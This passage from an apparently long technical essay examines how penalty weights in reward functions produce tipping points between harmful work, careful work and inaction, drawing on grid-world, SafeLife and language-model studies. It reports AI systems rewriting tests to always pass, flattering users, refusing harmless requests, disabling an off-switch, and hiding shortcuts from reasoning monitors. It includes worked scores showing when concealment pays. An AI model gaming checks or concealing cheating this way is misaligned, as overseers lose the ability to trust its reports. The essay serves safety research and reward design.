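A penalty on change of any kind can cause this jump even with perfect optimisation. Suppose the delivery robot can also stay in its depot for 0 points, and that the penalty counts 2 units of change for the walkway and 1.8 for the long route. The walkway then scores 10 − 2λ and the long route 7 − 1.8λ. The walkway scores higher than the long route until λ = 15, but its score falls below 0 once λ passes 5. The best strategy then jumps from the walkway to the depot, and no value of λ makes the robot take the long route.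 If the penalty counted only 0.5 units for the long route, the robot would take it for any λ between 2 and 14.

In the removal sweep, unlike in this example, performance had already dropped at weights just above 0.35 but side effects had not. With exact optimisation, the return can fall only if the counted harm falls too, so either training was imperfect near the switch, or the agents were changing fewer cells overall without sparing the green ones.

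In a third task, the agent only had to reach an exit. The direct route led through fragile green patterns or through robust yellow ones that soon grew back. The sweep varied both λ and the discount factor, and λ had a much larger effect. Larger penalties reduced the side effects, but the remaining side effects were still substantial, and no agent reliably learned to go through the yellow patterns.

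Wainwright and Eckersley's results suggest why a larger weight did not solve the problem. The yellow patterns change at random, so a penalty for differing from the starting state also applies to changes the agent did not cause. In their tests on levels with random growth, the penalty made agents disturb the yellow patterns more, because removing new cells brought the grid closer to its original state. Raising λ also strengthens that incentive.

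### The range between harm and inaction

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, use a vase and an omelette to illustrate how large a side-effect penalty should be. The penalty should make an agent walk round a vase, because the detour is short, but should not stop it from breaking eggs when its task is to make an omelette. A useful weight therefore lies between a lower threshold, above which the agent stops doing avoidable harm, and an upper one, above which it stops doing its task.

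Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found both in small grid worlds. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it does not actually pursue. For each possible action, it measures how much the action would change the agent's ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. The reward is

task reward − λ × (total change in ability)/(total ability after doing nothing).

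In one world, the agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck permanently. The agent did this at small values of λ, but at the default value of 0.67 it reached the goal without trapping the crate.

The upper tipping point is exactly λ = 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any of the extra goals. The change in ability then equals the total ability, so the change divided by the total is 1 and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, making this value negative, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal in the experiments. The switch came at the same λ in different environments and with different random goals because dividing by total ability fixes the scale of the penalty.

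Another of their worlds shows how a shift to inaction can look like safety. The agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Two versions of the method left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values the goal was no longer worth reaching.

The reason was that these versions failed to count most of the delayed effect of disabling the switch. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the penalty is 1 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The full method left the switch alone at λ = 0.67 because it compared the effects several steps ahead, not because the weight was larger.

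*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied the method to SafeLife, a larger environment. It tested final penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, with five seeds on each of three sets of levels. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the return of an agent with no penalty and caused just over half of the side effects. It became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving at larger values. Because the sweep tested only four coefficients, it does not precisely locate the point above 0.5 at which the agent stops moving.

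In a harder SafeLife task with random growth, the agent with the penalty earned 11% more reward than the one without and caused 61% fewer side effects. A penalty can't increase the task reward of a perfectly optimised agent, but Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have helped this agent learn by giving it extra guidance. In a sweep that starts from a poorly trained agent, reward and safety can therefore improve together before any trade-off appears.

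Krakovna and colleagues also ran a sweep, with eight weights from 0.1 to 300, but used it only to choose the best weight for each penalty, so their results do not locate the tipping points. In a world with a box that the agent could push into a corner, a penalty for making the starting state harder to reach failed even at its best weight. The penalty was the same whether or not the box ended up stuck for good, so no weight could make the agent prefer the careful route. The agent did solve the task when the penalty used their own measure, which counts how many states become harder to reach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still describes attainable utility preservation as a penalty weighted by the same coefficient λ.

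### Several penalties at once

Finding a workable range of weights gets harder as the number of penalties grows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal in an arena while meeting up to three requirements. These were to look at a marker 90% of the time, and to stay off lava and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time each. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

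| Requirements | Combinations of weights | Combinations that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so all seven weights met that requirement. Lava interferes much more. When Roy and colleagues added it, most combinations of weights led to either too much time on the lava or poor performance. Only two worked, 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0.

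Workable weights may exist despite the zero in the last row. Each combination had only one training run, so a good combination could have failed because of an unlucky seed. Neighbouring weights also differed by a factor of about two on average, so workable values could lie between them. But 343 runs without a success show how impractical a full grid is, even for three penalties. Roy and colleagues propose stating each requirement as a frequency and letting the training method adjust the weights.

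Their searches locate limit crossings, so they do not show whether the behaviour changes suddenly there.

### More capable agents under the same reward

A fixed weight can also become inadequate when the agent changes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built deliberately flawed rewards for four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these flawed rewards, which they called proxies, and called the intended reward the true reward. In some of the traffic tasks, the proxy had the right components but the wrong weights, while in others it measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area.

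Pan and colleagues kept each proxy reward fixed and varied the agent's abilities, for instance by changing the size of its neural network. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the change was abrupt, which they call a phase transition. One traffic task rewarded average speed, although the aim was to shorten journeys. Smaller networks let cars merge onto a motorway. Beyond a certain size, the networks held cars back on the slip road, so the motorway traffic moved quickly while the other drivers waited.

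The delivery robot shows how this relates to a tipping point in a weight. Suppose the penalty is fixed at λ = 1, and a clumsy robot earns only 8 points on the walkway while still causing 2 units of harm. Its total there is 6, so it takes the long route, which scores 7. As the robot gets better at driving through crowds, its task return on the walkway rises, and once that return passes 9, the walkway scores higher than the long route. The tipping point in λ is 0.5 for the clumsy robot and 1.5 for a skilled one that earns 10 points on the walkway, so a penalty of 1 is twice what the clumsy robot needed but too small for the skilled one.

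Pan and colleagues' results show that ability can trigger a harmful strategy. They did not sweep the reward weights, so the results don't show how much larger a weight would have prevented it. To test methods for detecting bad policies, one author labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic, leaving out unclear cases. In the two traffic tasks with wrong weights, 16 of the 22 labelled policies were problematic. Across the traffic and pandemic tasks, 38 of 74 were.

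More capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, so they also scored more points in the game. (Some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.)

The glucose task shows a trade-off but no obvious switch. The proxy rewarded a low risk of dangerous blood-sugar levels and ignored the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment was more expensive overall. Whether this is harmful depends on how much a patient values lower risk compared with lower cost.

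Agents could exploit a proxy reward even if it matched the true reward well in early tests. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 trials per policy. It was negative only in the traffic task that rewarded speed, but agents also exploited proxies with a clearly positive correlation. The correlation was usually lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, because training leads them to situations where the two rewards differ.

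Detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy caught some of the problems. In the two traffic tasks with wrong weights, one such detector rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time. In the pandemic task, it did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Later work describes the same failure as more gradual. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a higher proxy reward usually means better quality early in training, but that further optimisation produces outputs that score well mainly because of superficial features. According to the survey, large models then learn to look good under evaluation, and rarely fail at the whole task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals to limit how strongly an agent optimises a flawed objective.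 Such limits would keep a capable agent from reaching the harmful strategy, whereas a larger penalty would make that strategy less rewarding.

### Which studies locate a switch?

Only some of these experiments show a change of strategy, and fewer give its position on the scale of a reward weight.

| Study | What changes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues, HalfCheetah | Probably from speeding to keeping the limit | Some runs on each side at λ = 0.79 |
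| Spoor and colleagues, PointGoal1 | Return and cost fall together | Between λ = 2.31 and 4.67 |
| Weights & Biases, pattern removal | From harmful work to inaction | λ ≈ 0.35 |
| Weights & Biases, pattern creation | Reward traded against side effects | No switch reported |
| Turner and colleagues (2019), crate world | From harmful work to careful work, then to inaction | First at a small λ, then at λ = 1 |
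| Turner and colleagues (2020), SafeLife | From careful work to inaction | Above λ = 0.5 |
| Roy and colleagues | Requirements met or missed | 2 of 49 combinations, then 0 of 343 |
| Pan and colleagues | From acceptable to harmful work | At a certain network size, with fixed weights |

Of these, only the crate world clearly shows an agent going from harmful work to careful work and then to inaction as a single weight rises. It is tiny, and its agent stores a separate value for every situation, so near-perfect optimisation is possible. The lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, where larger penalties led to safer routes, is similarly small.

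Among agents with neural networks, SafeLife shows the clearest switch, at a weight of 0.35, but a designer would gain little by crossing it because the agent stops being useful. HalfCheetah is the best candidate for a switch that leaves the agent working, since the robots that kept to the speed limit still ran. Spoor and colleagues offer the training curves of individual seeds on request. Plotting the ten runs at each coefficient would show whether the robots divide into two groups and over what range of λ they move from one group to the other.

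## Do language models show such tipping points?

Unlike a robot that repeats one task throughout a weight sweep, a language model answers many kinds of prompt. A harmful answer earns more reward on some prompts than on others, so each prompt can have its own tipping point. If these points are spread out, raising a penalty changes a few answers at a time and the overall rate of harm falls gradually, but the rate falls steeply if they are close together. Training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others, which may make many of them switch at once.

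Language models sometimes behave very differently after their rewards change. But some of the best-known cases involve only two versions of a reward, which can show that behaviour changed but not at what weight.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

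The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this kind of feedback can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

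A tipping point would explain how that can happen, but a gradual response fits the account equally well. To see how a tipping point would work, suppose a candid answer scores 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 2 points to the flattering answer. The candid answer still leads by 1 point after either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 1 after both. If the response was gradual, each change may have made the answers slightly more flattering, and OpenAI could easily have missed a small increase because none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

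OpenAI's account gives neither the reward weights nor any results from varying them, so it does not locate a threshold. The case does show how such a shift can escape notice. Tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Only some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

### A slightly different reward model

Xu's experiment comes closer to a controlled test. Xu trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each. The second version differed from the first only in a slight change to the safety reward model. The third used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences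 on safety and human-values benchmarks that were not part of the training.

Xu presents these results as confirmation that a small change in the reward can shift the final policy, but the evidence is weaker than that because the paper doesn't quantify the change to the reward model. A change that seems small to its designer may have greatly altered the scores of many answers. Xu also trained only one model per version, so we can't separate the effect of the reward from noise in training.

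The result for the removed prompts is even harder to connect to the theory. Removing a prompt leaves the rewards for all the others unchanged, so an optimiser that could choose each answer separately would answer the remaining prompts as before. The difference must come from chance or from how a network generalises from ambiguous prompts to others.

Readers can misjudge even an exact reward weight if they don't know its units. Xu discusses a length penalty by Aggarwal and Welleck that taught a model to match a requested length, with a weight of only 0.0003. The penalty applies to every token (a word or part of a word) above or below the target, and a correct answer earns 1 point. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 0.3 points, and missing it by about 3,300 cancels the reward for being correct.

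### Cheating on programming tests

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied a setting in which harmful and harmless strategies are easy to tell apart. Models wrote programs, earning 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. They could also rewrite the tests, although no prompt suggested it. Replacing the tests with print statements that always passed earned the same 3.5 points as a correct solution.

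Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds. In roughly the first ten training steps, they often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own code failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time so that they always passed. After training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of the test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

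Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest solutions earned too little reward. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, but Llama still returned to cheating. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. A model normally produces 256 answers per step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

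The limit weakens the push towards honest solutions but does not change the reward for any answer, so the best policy stays the same. Sinha and colleagues' formula shows that the more frequent of two equally rewarded outcomes gets the larger push, and here a correct solution and a successful cheat earned the same reward. The experiment therefore concerns the learned tipping point rather than the optimal one. It also measures when cheating returns, so a run that would return to cheating late looks honest if training stops early.

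The penalty needed to stop the cheating depends on how good the model is at programming. If it solves a problem with probability s, an honest attempt that compiles earns 0.5 + 3s points on average. A successful cheat with a penalty of λ earns 3.5 − λ. The two tie when

λ = 3(1 − s).

To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed 3 on problems the model never solves and 1.5 on problems it solves half the time. Any positive penalty is enough on problems it always solves. When Phi-4-mini trained without access to the tests, it solved only 15.2% of the test problems, so most of its tipping points probably lie near 3. If the penalty applied to every cheat, a sweep over penalty sizes should therefore show a steep drop in cheating near 3, even though the problems differ.

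### A sweep over a cheating penalty

Wu and Tang's own penalty depends on a score that they calculate from the model's internal activations. They compared the activations for pairs of sentences, one about gaming a metric and one about serving its purpose, and used the difference to measure how strongly an answer resembles a shortcut. For each answer, z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average for its group of 16. Answers at or below the average lose nothing. For the others, one version of the penalty multiplies the reward by

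1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)),

where α is the penalty coefficient. The other version subtracts αz.

The table shows what these formulas do to a successful cheat with z = 1, and how often Phi-4-mini cheated after training with the multiplying version.

| α | Reward for the cheat, multiplying version | Measured cheating rate, multiplying version | Reward for the cheat, subtracting version |
|---|---|---|---|
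| 0 | 3.5 | 99.9% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 84.0% | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1.62 | 24.9% | 1.5 |

An honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. In the multiplying version, the reward for the cheat in the table drops below 0.5 at α = 1.17, and by about α = 1.71 every successful cheat with an above-average score earns less than 0.5. Most of the measured fall in cheating happened between α = 1 and α = 2, the same range as these calculated tipping points. In the subtracting version at α = 2, only cheats with z above 1.5 earn less than the failed honest attempt, which would explain why the cheating rate was still 64.8%.

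Raising α beyond 2 hardly reduced cheating further. A likely reason is that the penalty compares each answer with the rest of its group. If all 16 answers cheat, those with below-average scores keep their full 3.5 points however large α is.

These results are good evidence that a modest change in a reward weight can move a language model from mostly cheating to mostly not cheating. The model also remained useful, unlike the SafeLife agents that stopped doing their task. Without access to the tests, the model trained at α = 2 solved 12.0% of the problems, compared with 1.2% for the model trained with no penalty.

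The sweep doesn't show how abrupt the change is, because it tested nothing between 1 and 2 and the cheating rate is an average over many problems.

### A sweep over the weight on helpfulness

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, varied a weight over a much wider range. They trained a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model, with 7 billion parameters, to resist users who spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Another model scored each response for helpfulness and safety, and the reward was

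β × helpfulness + safety.

Here β is the weight on helpfulness, not a KL coefficient. Zhu and colleagues tested four values of β and also trained a model on helpfulness alone. A win rate below 50% means a judge preferred the original model's responses more often than the trained model's.

| Weight on helpfulness | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
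| 0 | 20.8% | 54.1% | 30.0% |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 58.2% | 28.1% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 54.1% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 26.2% | 52.9% | 30.0% |
| Helpfulness alone | 48.0% | 48.7% | 49.1% |

The share of successful attacks hardly changes as the weight of helpfulness relative to safety goes from 0 to 10. It rises to 49.1%, almost the same as the original model's 48.9%, only when the safety reward is removed. If there is a tipping point for harm, it lies where the weight of safety is between zero and a tenth of the weight of helpfulness, a range the sweep did not test.

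The win rate for helpfulness fell from 63.2% to 26.7% as the weight on the helpfulness reward rose from 0.1 to 1. This is strange because, under exact optimisation, giving a component more weight never lowers its return. Zhu and colleagues suggest that too much weight on helpfulness disrupts the pattern of refusing first and then explaining. That explanation fits poorly with the other results, because the model trained with a weight of 10 behaved almost like the one trained with no helpfulness reward.

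Alternatively, the runs at 0, 1 and 10 may have stayed close to the policy they started with, while the run at 0.1 moved to a more helpful one. Before reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues had trained the model on about 500 examples, most of them refusals. Another run supports this explanation. In it, they kept the weight at 0.1 but gave every turn of the conversation equal importance, instead of emphasising turns where the model's safety was inconsistent. The resulting model's win rate for helpfulness was only 27.4%, which they attribute to excessive refusal.

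Which runs escaped may have depended on chance. The results include only one figure per weight and no measure of variation between runs, so they can't establish that 0.1 is a special value.

### From harmful help to needless refusal

A language model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing everything that sounds dangerous. This resembles the switch to inaction in simulated agents, but it can happen separately for each prompt.

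Suppose that answering scores 3 points more than refusing on two requests, one harmful and one harmless but alarmingly worded. If the harm score for answering is 2 on the harmful request and 0.5 on the harmless one, the model starts refusing the harmful request at λ = 1.5 and the harmless one at λ = 6, so any λ between those values makes it refuse only the harmful request. If the harm score is 2 for both, the model starts refusing both at λ = 1.5, and no value of λ makes it refuse only the harmful one.

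Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found an extreme case of the second kind. They trained 54 small reward models on human preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and tested them on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The reward models trained only on harmlessness made the right choice for 98.67% of the prompts that a model should refuse, but for only 5.76% of the prompts that it should answer. Training a language model with such a score as its measure of harm would do little to teach it to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and adjusting the penalty coefficient would not fix this.

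Training a reward model on both kinds of preference did not fully solve the problem. These mixed models often failed on cases that at least one specialised model got right. Even when they chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero. When scores differ less, another part of the reward, such as a length penalty, can determine the answer on more prompts.

The experiments covered only the reward models, so they don't show how often a trained language model would refuse. Pandit and colleagues' language models became less helpful under a large fixed penalty, which suggests that the effect also occurs in trained language models.

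The choice of training prompts also matters, as Kim and Kumar (2026) explain in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. If every prompt is harmful and the reward depends only on safety, a model that always refuses gets nearly the highest possible reward. They therefore add harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness. The proportion of harmless prompts then acts much like a reward weight, because it determines how much reward a model loses by always refusing.

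Their experiments also show that the balance between two rewards can shift while their weights stay fixed. On harmful prompts, they rewarded a model both for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for ending with a safe answer, so that it would think about what a request involves before deciding whether to refuse. When both rewards applied to the whole output, the answers soon became about as safe as they could get. The reward for harmful reasoning then dominated training, and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts.

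Kim and Kumar next excluded from each update any output whose answer was already fully safe, and harmful reasoning decreased instead of increasing. Neither change in direction came from a new reward weight, so varying only the written weights would not have revealed the cause. Their final method applied one reward to the reasoning and the other to the answer. It scored 0.930 out of 1 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for training on answer safety without the extra reward.

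Safety training therefore does not have to make models refuse more. Zhu and colleagues found the same with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, another model that handles images. Training it on an existing safety dataset raised its refusals of harmless prompts on one benchmark from 17.0% to 27.0%, while their own method lowered them to 12.8%. Distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately widens the range of penalties that work, whereas increasing the penalty only moves a model along that range.

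### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

A penalty can also lead to a third behaviour, neither the original harm nor the intended alternative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

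During training, the model used 61% fewer terms related to shortcuts in its reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

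A comparison run provides evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. When the reasoning was hidden from the system that assigned the reward, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The quoted results do not include the number of shortcuts in that run, so the 26% increase might have happened even without the penalty, as models often find more shortcuts the longer they train.

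Xu reviews an earlier OpenAI experiment with a similar outcome. Baker and colleagues penalised a programming agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The agent solved more problems honestly than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor caught almost none of its remaining cheating. Xu describes this as an abrupt shift from one strategy to another. The experiment only compared training with and without the penalty, so it does not show whether the shift would be abrupt across a range of penalty weights.

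Even a penalty unrelated to cheating can lead models to conceal it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. A plausible explanation is that a KL penalty discourages every departure from the original model. Cheating earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty, but writing about it earns nothing.

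Three score lines are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an open shortcut earns 3 points more than honest work, and hiding the shortcut costs half a point of that gain. A monitor catches every open shortcut but only one in ten hidden ones, and each one caught costs λ points. Measured against honest work, the scores are:

| λ | Open shortcut (3 − λ) | Hidden shortcut (2.5 − 0.1λ) | Honest work | Best strategy |
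|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.48 | 0 | Open shortcut |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 0 | Hidden shortcut |
| 10 | −7 | 1.5 | 0 | Hidden shortcut |
| 30 | −27 | −0.5 | 0 | Honest work |

The best strategy changes from open to hidden shortcuts at λ = 0.56 and from hidden shortcuts to honest work only at λ = 25. If the monitor catches no hidden shortcuts, the second tipping point disappears and honest work is never the best strategy. *The Obfuscation Atlas* similarly reports that penalties based on deception detectors can lead to honesty at some settings and concealment at others.

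A sweep that used the same monitor to measure harm would put the main tipping point in the wrong place. At λ = 0.56, the measured rate of shortcuts would fall from 100% to 10%, even though the model would still take a shortcut every time. The coefficient would have to be about 45 times larger to produce honest work.

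## How much margin above a measured tipping point is enough?

Suppose a designer runs a sweep, measures the delivery robot's tipping point at 1.5, and sets the penalty coefficient λ to 3. The margin is the ratio of λ to the tipping point, which here is 2. That is enough only if the tipping point stays below 3. It can rise if a detector misses harm, the agent finds a way to cause harm that earns more reward, or somebody changes another part of the reward. The designer can roughly bound how much each of these would raise the tipping point and calculate the margin needed from those bounds.

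### Missed harm and false alarms

If a detector catches each unit of harm with probability p, a harmful strategy loses only pλ points per unit on average. It ties with the harmless one when

λ = extra return/(p × extra harm).

For the delivery robot, this is 1.5/p, which gives 3 for sensors that miss half of the collisions, as found earlier, and 15 for sensors that catch only one in ten.

False alarms make the harmless strategy less attractive. Suppose the robot comes close to two people per shift on either route. On the walkway it hits both, and on the long route it passes both safely. The detector reports a collision with probability p if there was one and with probability f if there was not. The walkway scores 10 − 2pλ and the long route 7 − 2fλ, so they tie at

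λ = 1.5/(p − f).

λ also has an upper limit, because the robot can score 0 points by staying in its depot. The long route scores less than 0 once λ exceeds 3.5/f.

| Detection rate p | False-alarm rate f | Long route beats walkway above | Depot beats long route above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | never |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.75 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 15 | 8.75 |

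In the last row, the best strategy jumps from the walkway to the depot at λ = 10, and no coefficient makes the long route best. This happens whenever f is more than 70% of p.

The difference p − f also determines which way a language model learns from a faulty checker. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO training with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. The model improves if the checker rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones, and gets worse if the reverse is true. They saw the same switch when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. A wrong program has no built-in advantage there, so any positive difference is enough. The walkway is worth 3 extra points to the robot, so in that case the difference has to exceed 1.5/λ, or 0.5 at λ = 3.

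With a KL term, poor detection makes the optimal robot take the walkway more often even before the tie. At λ = 3, with a KL coefficient of 1 and even starting odds, it takes the walkway on 5% of shifts if p − f is 1 and on 35% if p − f is 0.6, although λ is still above the tipping point of 2.5.

Detection rates also vary between strategies, so a tipping point calculated from the average rate can be too low. A detector might catch 90% of collisions overall but only 10% of those at a blind corner. If the robot can take its shortcut there for the same gain, the tipping point is 15 rather than 1.7.

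A driving experiment contains a case where p was zero. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars that drove among copies of themselves on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each car received randomly chosen penalty coefficients as part of its input, so a single network learned how to drive under many different rewards. For the tests, they set all the coefficients to their maximum, yet the cars still ran red lights. In about 16% of the 110 violations they inspected, the car had moved into the oncoming lane, where the simulated stop line did not reach and the penalty did not register. A larger penalty would not have changed that. (The rest mostly came from a mismatch between the training rules and the test's rules on cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed.)

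Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger the errors. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A flaw that worked only half the time was not worth exploiting, and the model did not learn to use it.

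### Calculating a worst-case coefficient

Let G be the most extra return a harmful strategy could earn and H the least extra harm it could cause. Let p be the lowest detection rate and F the most harm that false alarms could add to the harmless strategy's count. Any coefficient above

G/(pH − F)

is then sufficient, as long as pH is larger than F. This is the earlier ratio of largest gain to smallest harm, adjusted for a faulty detector.

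Suppose a reward model scores the robot's task performance and can be wrong by half a point on each route. The walkway might then earn 4 extra points instead of 3. If H is at least 1.8, p at least 0.8 and F at most 0.2, the worst-case coefficient is 4/(0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2) = 3.2. Although no single error is large, this is about 2.2 times the nominal coefficient of 1.5.

The same bounds also give an upper limit on the coefficient. The long route might score only 6.5 points before false alarms, so the depot could become the best choice at 6.5/0.2 = 32.5. A coefficient of 10 is about three times the lower limit and a third of the upper one, which leaves room for mistakes in the bounds. If F could be as high as 1 rather than 0.2, the lower limit would be 9.1 and the upper one 6.5. No coefficient would then satisfy both limits, and the designer would have to improve the detector first.

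A designer can estimate the detection rate p by staging collisions. If the detector catches 45 out of 50, the true rate could be as low as 80% at 95% confidence, so the tipping point could be as high as 1.9 instead of the estimated 1.7. If it catches 5 out of 50, the true rate could be as low as 4%, and the tipping point could be as high as 37.5 instead of 15. A poor detector needs a larger penalty and also a proportionally larger margin, because the relative error in its estimated detection rate is larger.

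The designer shouldn't count these corrections twice. If the sweep that found the tipping point used the same detector and reward model, the measured tipping point already includes their errors on the strategies the agents in that sweep tried. The margin then has to cover only strategies the sweep missed and anything that changes later.

Multiplying the worst-case errors together gives a safer margin than assuming the errors are independent. Suppose three errors could each raise the tipping point by a factor of 1.5, and each has a 5% chance of exceeding that factor. Multiplying the three factors gives a margin of 3.4. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a margin of 2.0 covers their combined effect 95% of the time. Independence is a risky assumption because optimisation tends to find strategies for which the reward is too high and the detector too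 weak, so several errors can favour harm at once.

Some reward errors affect training less than the worst case implies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a reward is wrong only about outputs the starting policy rarely produces, training goes almost as it would with the correct reward. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact updates. It also requires those outputs to be exponentially rarer at the start the longer training runs, so a designer planning a much longer run can't assume the policy won't learn a harmful strategy just because it was rare at the start.

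Robust optimisation means choosing a decision that works for every value in a stated range, and the worst-case formula is a simple example. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses a related idea to set the weights from people's preferences. A person chooses between two hypothetical outcomes, and each choice rules out some possible weights. If they prefer 7 points with no collisions to 10 points with two, λ must be above 1.5. If they would also accept one collision for 20 extra points, λ must be below 20. Each new question splits the remaining range near its middle, and the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of weights times the logarithm of the precision.

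The result is a range of acceptable weights, and a designer can pick one far from both ends. But this range reflects only what the person wants. It does not allow for missed collisions or for strategies nobody has thought of. A single mistaken answer can also permanently exclude the right weight.

### How a margin disappears

All the rows below have λ = 4 and 2 units of extra harm. The harmful strategy is best when the margin is below 1.

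| Situation | Extra return from harm | Detection rate | Tipping point | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first measured | 3 | 100% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| More capable agent | 6 | 100% | 3 | 1.3 |
| Task reward tripled | 9 | 100% | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Longer detours after deployment | 12 | 100% | 6 | 0.7 |
| Weaker detection | 3 | 60% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| More capable agent and weaker detection | 6 | 60% | 5 | 0.8 |

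The original margin is enough if the agent becomes more capable or detection weakens, but not if both happen. Both may well happen together, because a more capable agent can also be harder to check. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose detection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. With no false alarms, that drop would move the robot's tipping point from 2.2 to 8.8. The rates were measured on fixed models rather than during reinforcement learning, so they don't show how quickly detection would decline during training.

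Rescaling the other rewards can shrink the margin even when the penalty stays the same, which makes the change easy to overlook. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that the meaning of a hand-set collision penalty depends heavily on the size of the other rewards. For example, a team that triples the reward for prompt delivery cuts its margin to a third.

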